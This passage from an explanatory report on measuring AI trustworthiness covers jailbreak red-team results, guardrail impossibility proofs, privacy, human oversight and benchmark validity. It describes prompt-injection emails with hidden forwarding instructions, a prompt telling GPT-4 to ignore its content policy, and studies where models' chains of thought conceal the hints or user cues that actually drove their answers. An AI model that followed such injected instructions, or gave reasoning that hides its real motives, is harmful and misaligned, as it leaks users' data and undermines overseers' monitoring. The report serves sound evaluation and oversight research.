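Even the ranking depends on the attacker, since Opus 5 looks safer than Fable 5.1 in the second row and much less safe in the third. The percentages also understate what a persistent attacker can do. With the added safeguard, the stronger attacker succeeded in 12.80% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, but it succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically favorable to the attacker, which trained on the scenarios Gray Swan used for the evaluation. Real attackers rarely know their target so well, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

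When a filter flags a request as dangerous for cybersecurity reasons, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5.1. In the third row, all the successful attacks counted against Fable 5.1 happened when the older model answered, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. So a safeguard against one kind of misuse made the system more vulnerable to another, and a test of the model alone would have missed this.

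OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, on almost the same fixed set, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for Fable 5.1 is 1.0%, but the companies ran the test with different safeguards, so the comparison is rough. For jailbreaks, OpenAI also uses adaptive attackers and counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts, which is the right way to count if a single successful attack is enough to do the damage.

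Safeguards against jailbreaks have improved, but they can still be broken. The British government's AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that its testers found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request in every system they examined. However, the expert time they needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

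### What NIST's proof shows

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that "no finite set of guardrails" is robust against all adversarial prompts. A guardrail is a rule, filter or monitor that blocks forbidden requests or outputs. NIST concluded that developers should keep monitoring and updating their systems rather than treat security as a one-off job. The proof, by the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, had appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May as *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026).

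The argument adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless padding.
2. Pick a large number $n$. Only finitely many programs are $n$ bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. So for infinitely many forbidden prompts it is true that every program that prints them is longer than $n$ bits.
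3. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this statement for some prompt. Then a program could search through all prompts and all proofs, and print the first prompt whose proof the checker accepts.
4. That program consists of some fixed code plus the number $n$, which takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down. For large $n$ it is much shorter than $n$ bits, yet it prints a prompt that supposedly no such short program can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement.

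This shows that for any checker, there is some truth about the forbidden prompts that it can't verify. Vassilev then infers that some prompts will evade any guardrail, but this doesn't follow. The unverifiable truth is about the length of the programs that print a prompt, and a guardrail can block the prompt without determining that length. A guardrail that blocks everything lets no forbidden prompt through, although it can't verify anything. If the policy only bans a certain phrase, a filter that looks for the phrase enforces it perfectly.

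Vassilev's second theorem covers real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. It has a further problem because, in one of the two cases in its proof, the statement the checker fails to verify is false, and a checker should not verify false statements.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a sounder result, about outputs instead of prompts. A policy is *decidable* if a program can determine, for any text, whether the text breaks it. If a model can produce any text of any length, a perfect guard exists exactly when the policy is decidable. A list of banned phrases is decidable, but a ban on every program that would ever perform some harmful action is not. Any guard that blocks all of those programs must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

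Amer and colleagues acknowledge the theorem's limits. Real models have a maximum output length, so a perfect guard exists in principle, even if only as an impossibly long list. The theorem also sets no minimum average error rate. A buyer can use it to reject a general promise of perfection, but not to learn whether a guard will fail once in ten attempts or once in a billion.

They recommend that a policy state what error rate is acceptable, for which use and against which attacker. They also point out that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on a specified action if it observes every action and can block any of them. For example, a bank can ensure that an email assistant never sends a payment, even though nobody can be sure of spotting every hidden instruction in an inbox.

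NIST advises searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails, and limiting the damage when a guardrail fails. This is good advice, but the table of Gray Swan's results is better evidence for it. In those results, training the attacker for longer and on more varied attacks raised its success rate against the same model from about 9% to 57%.

### Differential privacy and epsilon

For privacy, the leading mathematical definition is *differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. The idea is that an analysis should give nearly the same results whether or not any one person's data is included. Let $M$ be the analysis, which must involve some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one person. $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

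$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P(M(D') \in S)$$

Epsilon ($\varepsilon$) limits how much anyone can learn from the result about whether a person was in the data. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 1% chance that an employee is in an addiction clinic's records, and then the clinic publishes statistics. Those statistics can multiply the employer's odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Largest factor | A 1% suspicion can rise to at most |
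|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 17% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% |

These are worst cases, and a real release usually reveals less. Still, a company that advertises differential privacy without giving its epsilon has told its customers very little. With an epsilon of 0.1, the employee has almost nothing to fear from being in the data, while at 8 the proof alone gives hardly any reassurance.

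The clinic can add random noise with an average size of $1/\varepsilon$ to a count before publishing it. Developers training a model usually cap each record's influence on each training step and then add noise to the total. They also tend to allow a tiny probability, called delta, that the limit fails.

### What a proof about training data leaves open

Differential privacy limits what someone can learn about a person from that person's participation in a dataset, but not what they can learn in other ways. If a study finds that smokers are more likely to get lung cancer, an insurer can raise a smoker's premium whether or not that smoker took part. Similarly, a language model can learn from millions of strangers which questions people tend to ask early in pregnancy, and infer from a user's questions that she is pregnant. It could do this even if its developer had trained it with a strict differential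 privacy guarantee, such as an epsilon of 0.1.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on the unit it protects. If it covers single documents and a person appears in ten of them, the epsilon for that person is up to ten times as large. An epsilon of 1 per document can become 10 for the person, which raises the largest factor by which their data can change the probability of an output from 2.7 to about 22,000.

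A deployed assistant also reads material that was never in its training data, such as its user's inbox. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages. If the attack works, private information leaks, even if the model's developers handled its training data carefully. Resistance to prompt injection therefore protects privacy, as do limits on which files the assistant can open. NIST lists the inference of previously private information among the new risks that AI systems create, a broader concern than epsilon covers.

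### Privacy costs small groups the most

Suppose a health authority publishes the number of people with a disease in each district, with an epsilon of 0.1. The noise then has an average size of 10 people. A district with 5,000 residents and 500 cases might report 510, which shifts its rate from 10% to 10.2%. A district with 50 residents and 5 cases might report 15, which turns 10% into 30%, or it might report minus 5. The small district would need an epsilon of 10 to make its rate as precise as the large district's, and that would guarantee its residents almost no privacy.

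The error in the rate is roughly $1/(\varepsilon n)$ for a group of $n$ people, so for a given epsilon the main way to reduce it is to use more data. This is why NIST warns that privacy techniques can reduce accuracy particularly when data is sparse. The same error makes fairness audits harder, because an auditor who gets only noisy counts will struggle to estimate error rates for small groups, where a model is most likely to go wrong.

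Trained models show a similar pattern, because the noise hides what the model could have learned from a few records. In 2019 Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov trained a classifier to tell men's faces from women's. It was already less accurate for Black faces than for White ones, and private training widened the gap.

Better methods have since reduced the overall loss of accuracy. In 2022 Soham De and colleagues at DeepMind raised the best accuracy of privately trained models on CIFAR-10 from 71.7% to 81.4%, at an epsilon of 8 and without extra data, mainly by using larger models and better training choices. That part of the loss had come from poor technique rather than the mathematics of privacy. However, an epsilon of 8 is a weak guarantee, and higher average accuracy does not by itself close the gap between groups.

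### Robustness against ordinary accuracy

Robustness can also conflict with accuracy. Suppose a spam filter has two clues to whether a message is junk. The message's wording gives the right answer 99% of the time, and the sender's record does so only 90% of the time. Spammers can change the wording but can't fake the record. Assume the two clues' errors are independent, and that the filter receives 1,000 genuine messages and 1,000 junk messages.

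The hard cases are messages with harmless wording from senders with a bad record. On an ordinary day, 99 of these messages are genuine and 9 are junk, so the most accurate filter lets them all through and classifies 99% of all messages correctly. But if the spammers disguise their wording, all 1,000 junk messages get through. A filter that blocks the hard cases stops 900 of the disguised messages, but on an ordinary day its accuracy is only 94.5%, because it also blocks the 99 genuine messages.

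With only these two clues, even a cleverer filter cannot avoid the choice. A third clue that was accurate and hard to fake would make the conflict much smaller. Similarly, the new method for certified accuracy on images gave up much less accuracy for the same guaranteed distance. It is therefore worth asking whether a claimed trade-off follows from the information available or only from the current method.

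Safeguards on current language models have a comparable problem. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cyberattacks than its predecessors, and accepts that the filters will therefore block some harmless requests. They may, for example, block a software engineer trying to repair a security flaw.

NIST tells organisations to balance such characteristics according to context. For the spam filter, the right balance depends partly on how much worse it is to hide a genuine message than to let a junk one through. If the two are equally bad, blocking the hard cases is better once spammers disguise more than about a tenth of their junk. If hiding a genuine message is five times as bad, blocking is better only if they disguise more than half. If it is ten times as bad, blocking is never worthwhile, even if all the junk is disguised. The mailbox owner can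 use past mail to estimate how often spammers disguise junk, but must decide how many junk messages would be as bad as one missed hospital letter, because testing the filter can't measure that.

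## Can transparency, human oversight and accountability be measured?

Transparency, human oversight and accountability can't be measured by testing a system alone, as a spam filter's robustness can. They concern what people know about the system, whether they catch its mistakes, and who answers for the mistakes they miss. When researchers and auditors do measure them, they usually record whether a document, an explanation or a reviewer is present, which is much easier to establish than whether it helps anybody.

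### What companies publish

The best-known measure of disclosure is an index compiled by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton. It rates companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, giving a company one point for each indicator on which it disclosed enough. Of the indicators, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

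Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the team searched public documents for the other six. Two team members independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed in 89.4% of cases. They settled the rest by discussion. The companies were then allowed to respond, and their responses raised the average score by almost ten points.

The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about what went into their models, earning on average 27% of the available points. Twelve of the 13 companies published results of capability tests, but only two published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a reader can't tell how much of a high accuracy score came from memorized answers.

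The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues describe the latest figure as a deterioration. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, published its energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. However, the team also replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, left only nine unchanged and made several stricter. The set of companies changed too, so the 17-point fall overstates how much the companies' behaviour changed.

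The scoring is careful, but every point counts equally. Publishing terms of use, which a company has legal reasons to do anyway, earns as much as naming the main sources of licensed data. A company can also earn a point by stating that it lacks information, such as how much energy the training used, and naming the supplier who has it. That is fair, since a company can't publish what it doesn't know, but the public still doesn't learn how much energy was used.

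The index also doesn't measure whether the published facts are reassuring. A company could score 100 with a bad model by honestly documenting its flaws. A hospital that wants to buy a model would do better to read the disclosures than to compare total scores. It would also need newer disclosures, because the 2025 scores cover models that have since been replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

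### Does an explanation give the real reason?

One of the 100 indicators is whether users can see the text a model produces before its final answer. The company gets the point for showing this text, whether or not the text explains anything.

An explanation is *faithful*, or has *fidelity*, to the degree that it reports what caused the output. Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan and gives low income as the reason. If a tester raises the income on the form and the software still refuses, but changing the postcode gets the loan approved, the explanation was unfaithful, even if it sounded sensible. Testers can run this experiment in seconds on a system that takes a form and returns a decision.

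Language models are harder to test. Many of them write a *chain of thought*, a step-by-step text that precedes the answer and looks like an explanation of it. The usual way to test whether it is one is to plant a hint. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version:

1. Ask the model a set of questions and keep those it answers correctly.
2. Ask them again with a hint that suggests a wrong answer.
3. Pick out the cases in which the model switches to the suggested answer.
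4. Count the share of these cases in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint's influence.

The model had answered correctly without the hint, so a lack of knowledge probably does not explain why it switched to the wrong answer. When a model switches and then writes three paragraphs of chemistry to support the wrong answer, those paragraphs are a rationalisation.

Anthropic's researchers ran a test of this kind in 2025 with six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so readers can't treat length as a sign of openness.

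Young tried the same six types of hint on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted the rate better than model size did. For hints that play on a model's tendency to agree with people, the average rate was 53.9%.

The higher figures depend partly on the scoring method, so they are uncertain evidence of progress. Young reports that three automated methods scored the same 10,276 answers and gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On the hints that invite agreement, some methods matched each other barely more often than chance. Which text people read also matters. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

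A hint in a quiz is also artificial. An assistant with access to somebody's files may pick up cues from emails or notes that nobody planted. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models...*, asked 15 models about contested issues, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each request came with a clue to the user's views, either in the user's message or in material that a software tool returned. Some clues stated the views outright, and others left the model to infer them, for instance from a browser history.

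The team counted how many of the answers that matched the user's views had a chain of thought that recorded a decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 models, this share was lower when the clue came through a tool rather than a message, and also lower when the model had to infer the user's views. The gap between the message and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for one model to 77 for another. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

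Some of the matching answers may have been coincidences, although Gema and colleagues counted only questions on which the same model took no firm side without a clue. Coincidence also poorly explains the gap, because the clue was worded identically in the message and in the tool's output. The result is a problem for anyone who hopes to supervise an email assistant by reading its chain of thought, because such an assistant gets most of what it reads through tools.

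Chains of thought can be unfaithful even when the prompt contains no hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) counts it as a sign of unfaithfulness when a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports each with different arguments. If a model answers yes to both "Is the Rhine longer than the Elbe?" and "Is the Elbe longer than the Rhine?", at least one of its arguments is probably a rationalisation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a less obvious case, in which a model makes a mistake in its written steps but still reaches the right answer, so it must have done some of the work outside the text.

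An explanation can also be judged by whether it helps people predict what the model will do next. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that finds odd behaviour in ordinary use and investigates it by editing the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short code function whose inputs were named "max" and "min", giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the inputs were renamed "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. Someone who thought the names had misled the model would have correctly predicted this drop.

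Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to test three tools that read a model's internal activity. They asked a second AI model to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the first model's behaviour, with and without each tool. None of the tools improved the predictions. Anyone could find the cause in these cases by editing the prompt, so the tools may still be useful elsewhere, but the result is a bad sign for cases where nobody can check.

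Training a model to predict its own behaviour worked better. But a different model trained on the same data predicted that behaviour just as well, so there was no sign that the first model had special access to its own workings.

Chains of thought are still worth reading. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found them more faithful when a model needs the written steps to do the task. If a model writes out a plan to cheat, a monitor can act on it, though a chain of thought that shows no problem is only weak evidence that there is none. But an explanation that omits the real reason for a decision is useless to a rejected job applicant who wants to appeal. In Young's test, the models left out the hint in roughly 10% to 60% of the cases in which it had changed their answer.

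### Do human reviewers catch mistakes?

The AI Act requires controls that let a person override a high-risk system, and many other laws and guidelines make similar demands. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, and fourteen stress that a person must keep some discretion. The remaining seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines the word precisely. Green objects that all 41 assume people can provide this oversight.

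The main reason to doubt it is *automation bias*, people's tendency to defer to an automated system and check less carefully. It can lead to errors of omission, such as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour because the software didn't mark it. It can also lead to errors of commission, such as when she orders a biopsy because the software marked a shadow that an older scan shows is harmless.

According to Green, police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Explanations do not reliably help, and in some experiments Green cites, they led people to trust wrong advice more. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

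People also make mistakes when they override a tool's advice. American judges often override risk scores, frequently to detain defendants whom the tool recommended for release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score.

The number of times a reviewer overrides the system is a poor measure of oversight. Green notes that European and British guidance treats a decision as automated if the reviewer agrees with the system too often. Suppose software makes recommendations on 1,000 benefit claims and gets 950 right. One reviewer corrects 30 of the 50 mistakes but also overturns 95 correct recommendations, which leaves 885 correct decisions, fewer than the software's 950. A second reviewer corrects the same 30 mistakes and changes nothing else, which leaves 980. An auditor who counted overrides would rate the first reviewer higher, with 125 overrides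 to the second's 30, even though the first reviewer made the results worse.

A better test is to mix cases with known answers into reviewers' work and record both the mistakes they catch and the correct recommendations they wrongly change. This requires agreement on the right decision, and policies do not always make clear what reviewers are supposed to do. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score must be allowed to change sentences to be of any use, but that is the influence that worried the court.

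### An experiment with recruiters and bankers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight directly. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend money to. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed a timed addition task and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had done well.

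About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received them from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants who had a model which one it was, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no visible difference, since participants followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women over men. The fair model removed this preference, while the generic model led them to discriminate against women and against Italians.

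Gaudeul and colleagues do not attribute this to automation bias. Even when a model graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so they ignored most of the advice. They call this *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on a machine's recommendations. The two findings are compatible, because advice that people mostly ignore can still change enough close decisions to affect the outcome for a whole group.

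The experiment tested more than whether people can spot mistakes, however, because rejecting a biased recommendation could cost them money. The generic model was more accurate than the fair one in the researchers' own validation, at about 91% against 85%, and most participants would have earned more by following either model than they did by making their own choices. This financial incentive may make the experiment more realistic. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants described their role as representing their employer's point of view and showed no wish to challenge its guidelines.

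The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports similar evidence from an experiment at the University of Washington. Researchers had people choose three of five candidates to interview, first unaided and then with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The participants' choices mirrored the bias in the advice.

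### When oversight might work

Defenders of human oversight can reply that these studies examined bad oversight. A reviewer who has two minutes per case, sees the same data as the software and answers to a manager who dislikes delays will catch few errors. On this view, oversight works if reviewers have enough time, information that lets them judge the case for themselves, and the authority to overrule the system.

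There is some evidence for this. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses software to help decide which reports of child neglect and abuse to investigate. Supervisors have full discretion over the decision, and Green cites an evaluation which found that staff overrode many of the software's errors. They presumably also knew things from the telephone call that were missing from the data. Other experiments have found that people use an algorithm better if they must make a preliminary decision before seeing its advice. Making that decision first takes longer, so the finding gives some indirect support to the demand for time.

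Green doubts that such measures can solve the problem. Most reviewers in courts and welfare offices already have the authority to override an algorithm, and they often use it badly. He also sees a contradiction in the arrangement, because an agency usually adopts an algorithm on the grounds that it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions.

The second objection is strong when the reviewer has only the information the software has, but much weaker when the reviewer also knows something else, such as how frightened a caller sounded. Oversight is therefore likely to work best where people have information of their own. The Allegheny case fits that, but a single evaluation can't establish it. The European experiment varied only the advice, so it can't show what more time or better information would have achieved. It does suggest that reviewers need a reason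 to object when objecting is against their employer's interest, and the usual list leaves this out.

### Who answers for the result

Human oversight is also a way to assign responsibility. Corrêa (2025), in *Better together*, identifies this as one of the main arguments for oversight, since it gives the task to identifiable people. However, the person named may not be the one who should be held responsible.

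Green describes a case in which Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the officers, and the chief said that the investigation had failed, not the software. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. An auditor using a checklist could have confirmed that a human was responsible, even though the people who made the most important decision escaped blame.

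Measures of accountability tend to be checklists of this kind. The Transparency Index has three accountability indicators, which cover whether a company has a body that reviews models before release, whether it discloses a policy to protect whistleblowers, and what it has promised governments. A company earns the same point whether its review board approves every model or rejects half of them. The 2025 edition dropped indicators on whether companies justify the enforcement of their usage rules and let users appeal. It replaced them with indicators on how often companies enforce the rules and how the rules vary by region.

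The table shows how far apart existence and effect can be.

| Arrangement | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | The system stores records of its decisions | Investigators have used the records to find out what went wrong in a disputed case |
| A named person | A name and a job description | That person has stopped or changed a system when others wanted to go ahead |
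| Review before release | A board with minutes of its meetings | The board has found serious flaws, and the developers have fixed them |
| A route of appeal | A form and a deadline | People with a wrong decision find the form, use it and win |
| Whistleblower protection | A published policy | Employees have reported problems and kept their jobs |

An auditor can check the middle column in an afternoon by asking for documents. To check the right-hand column, the auditor needs cases in which something went wrong and a judgment about what should have happened. Some successes also go unrecorded. If developers fix a flaw because they expect the review board to ask about it, the board's minutes will show only approvals.

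Figures on appeals are particularly easy to misread. Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses 500 people, but only 50 appeal, and 40 win. The office can report that 80% of appeals succeed, which makes it sound responsive, but it has corrected only 8% of its wrongful refusals. Its record would have looked even better if nobody had appealed. Green makes a related criticism of laws that give people a right to human review after an automated decision, because many of those affected don't know about the right or can't afford to pursue it.

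The office could estimate the true figure by taking a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed and having experienced staff decide them from scratch. This costs money and is likely to reveal mistakes that the office would then have to correct, so few offices will want to do it unless somebody requires it.

Green proposes a requirement of this sort for government agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that the algorithm improves its staff's decisions and that the planned oversight works. It could go ahead only after public review and approval. This would put responsibility on the people who choose the system instead of the people who operate it. However, auditors might check only that the written justification exists, so the proposal depends on reviewers who are willing to reject weak evidence.

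## How well do existing tests cover the principles?

Researchers have many formulas for fairness but few ways to tell whether an appeal procedure or a review board works. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) counted the measures that computing researchers had proposed for each of the eleven principles that Jobin, Ienca and Vayena found in their 84 documents.

### What 791 measures cover

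The team searched two large databases of computing research for papers from January 2017 to August 2023, followed up citations, and asked three experts what was missing. They kept 257 peer-reviewed papers, which contained 791 measures.

They recorded which principle and which part of the system each measure covered. They also applied three linked concepts from safety engineering. An *attribute* is a property that a tester can observe, a *hazard* is an attribute outside its acceptable range, and a *harm* is what a person suffers as a result. For a spam filter, the attribute could be the share of genuine Somali messages it hides. The hazard would be a share far higher than for English messages, and the harm would be a missed hospital appointment.

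| Principle | Measures | Share of all 791 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 | 46.4% |
| Transparency | 167 | 21.1% |
| Privacy | 112 | 14.2% |
| Trust | 84 | 10.6% |
| The other seven together | 79 | 10.0% |

The top four principles account for about 90% of the measures. The other seven are autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence, solidarity, dignity, sustainability and responsibility. Some measures count under two principles, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%. The order more likely reflects how easy each principle is to measure than how often the documents mention it. Anyone with a table of decisions can calculate a fairness metric, but there is no agreed formula for dignity. Responsibility and non-maleficence each appear in 60 of the 84 documents, while privacy, which is in the top four, appears in only 47.

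The 90% figure also slightly overstates coverage. Almost all the trust measures concern how users respond to a system's output, so about a tenth of all measures address users' trust rather than the system's trustworthiness.

Most measures assess the model (57.3%) or its output (42.6%), and some assess both. Only 16.2% assess the data. Very few assess a whole system, and most of those measure energy use or emissions. In the health-care case, a measure of the model alone would have missed the cut-off and the doctors' decisions.

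Only 213 of the measures (26.9%) came with a criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers that gave one discussed where to set a threshold. Some criteria were hard to apply. For example, one required a good explanation to be sparse but left the person measuring it to decide how sparse.

Rismani and colleagues found no case where anyone had empirically traced a measurement of a component to harm that users suffered. One of their examples, the HONEST score, is the share of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. It can show that a model produces insults, but not who read them or what effect they had. Measuring hazards is still worthwhile because a company should act before anyone is hurt. But if nobody knows how much harm a given score leads to, any threshold is largely a guess, which may be partly why so few papers propose one.

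The review's search ended in August 2023, so it missed most of the tests that researchers have since built for language models. The review covered only computing research, and sorting measures by hazard and harm took a good deal of judgment. It probably also undercounts work on safety and robustness, because researchers who study attacks on image classifiers seldom describe their work as ethics research.

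The OECD's catalogue of 938 tools provides a partial check on the first review. Papademas and colleagues found that the tools most often address transparency, followed by fairness and robustness, while few address explainability, digital security or the environment. The first review therefore probably found few robustness measures because of how the team searched, but sustainability is poorly covered in both sources.

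### How sound are the newer benchmarks?

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed benchmarks for language models in *Measuring what Matters*, a separate review with almost the same title. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, up to 2024, and used keywords and an AI model to narrow these to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and recorded how each benchmark defined, sampled and scored what it was meant to measure.

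Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Benchmarks for alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend) often had this problem because they test for qualities such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just over half the papers (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, even counting those that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better.

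Only 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. If a model gets 80% right on a benchmark of 200 questions, its score on another 200 questions of the same kind would typically differ by about three percentage points through chance alone. A ranking that puts a model with 82% above one with 80% may therefore reflect only the choice of questions.

Where a test's questions come from also matters. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score on it doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers. A bias test made up of well-known stereotypes could have the same weakness, because developers have had years to train those particular answers out of their models.

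Only about 36 of the 445 benchmarks concerned alignment, so these figures describe language-model testing in general. Agreement between two reviewers coding the same paper was moderate, so the figures are approximate. Even so, nothing in the review suggests that benchmarks published since Rismani's search have closed the gap.

### How a suite reaches a verdict

Few buyers will read the results of dozens of separate benchmarks, so researchers combine them into suites. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from eight perspectives, using existing datasets along with prompts designed to make the models misbehave. GPT-4 usually did better on the standard tests but was easier to mislead, possibly because it followed misleading instructions more precisely.

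They also tested six small open models and scored each one out of 100 on each perspective (higher is better). The first eight rows below show their rounded results for three of the models. The last two rows are calculated from those results.

| Perspective | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding toxic text | 80 | 47 | 41 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | 98 | 87 | 77 |
| Robustness to attacks on the wording | 51 | 57 | 64 |
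| Robustness to unfamiliar inputs | 76 | 74 | 88 |
| Robustness to misleading examples | 56 | 81 | 78 |
| Privacy | 97 | 70 | 66 |
| Machine ethics (judging moral matters) | 41 | 86 | 77 |
| Fairness | 100 | 78 | 64 |
| Simple average | 74.7 | 72.5 | 69.2 |
| Lowest score | 41 | 47 | 41 |

TrustLLM followed in 2024. According to *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024), it set out principles for eight dimensions and tested 16 models on six of them, using more than 30 datasets. It did not test transparency or accountability, which are hard to judge from a model's answers.

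Later suites mostly extended this design to other kinds of model. *MultiTrust* (2024) covers models that also take images. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) assesses language models on the same six dimensions as TrustLLM. *TrustLDM* (2026) covers diffusion language models, which don't write strictly one word after another, and criticises the older suites for relying on fixed questions. Once the questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and developers can train for them to climb a leaderboard. The results also age quickly, and *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) describes DecodingTrust and TrustLLM as snapshots in time.

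Test suites for *agents*, models that carry out tasks with software tools, have begun to appear. In *AgentAudit*, Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026) found that models that completed similar numbers of tasks could differ sharply in trustworthiness. Given a malicious task, one model may fail because it lacks the ability, another may fail safely by refusing, and a third may carry it out. A pass-or-fail score can't properly separate these cases. A larger gap is that no benchmark checks whether an agent's goals drift over hours or days of continuous work, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

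### What an average hides

Llama 2 7B is the most trustworthy model in the table if the scores are simply averaged. NIST holds that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic, and by that measure GPT-3.5 ranks first and the other two models tie. Wang and colleagues sensibly did not combine the eight scores, but each score is itself an average.

GPT-4's score of 77 for avoiding stereotypes is an average across three situations, and it doesn't describe the model's behavior in any of them. GPT-4 scored 99 with an ordinary prompt, 93 with a prompt that told it to ignore its content policy, and 40 with a prompt that also told it to be biased against particular groups. A school whose pupils ask ordinary questions would see results close to the 99, but a public website that attracts pranksters should worry about the 40.

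Llama 2 7B's perfect fairness score calls for even more caution. The test asks a model to predict from personal details, including sex and race, whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year. It scores the answers by demographic parity, so a model that answers no for everybody gets 100. Four of the six small models scored 100, and Wang and colleagues warn that a higher fairness score also indicates less ability to predict. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* tested 53 models and found that those ranking higher on knowledge tests tended to rank lower on this test, and that this relation was stronger than the one between this test and other bias tests. A model that has learned more about real differences in income may show larger gaps between groups. Without the fairness row, GPT-3.5 has the highest average, at 71.7 against 71.1 for Llama 2 7B.

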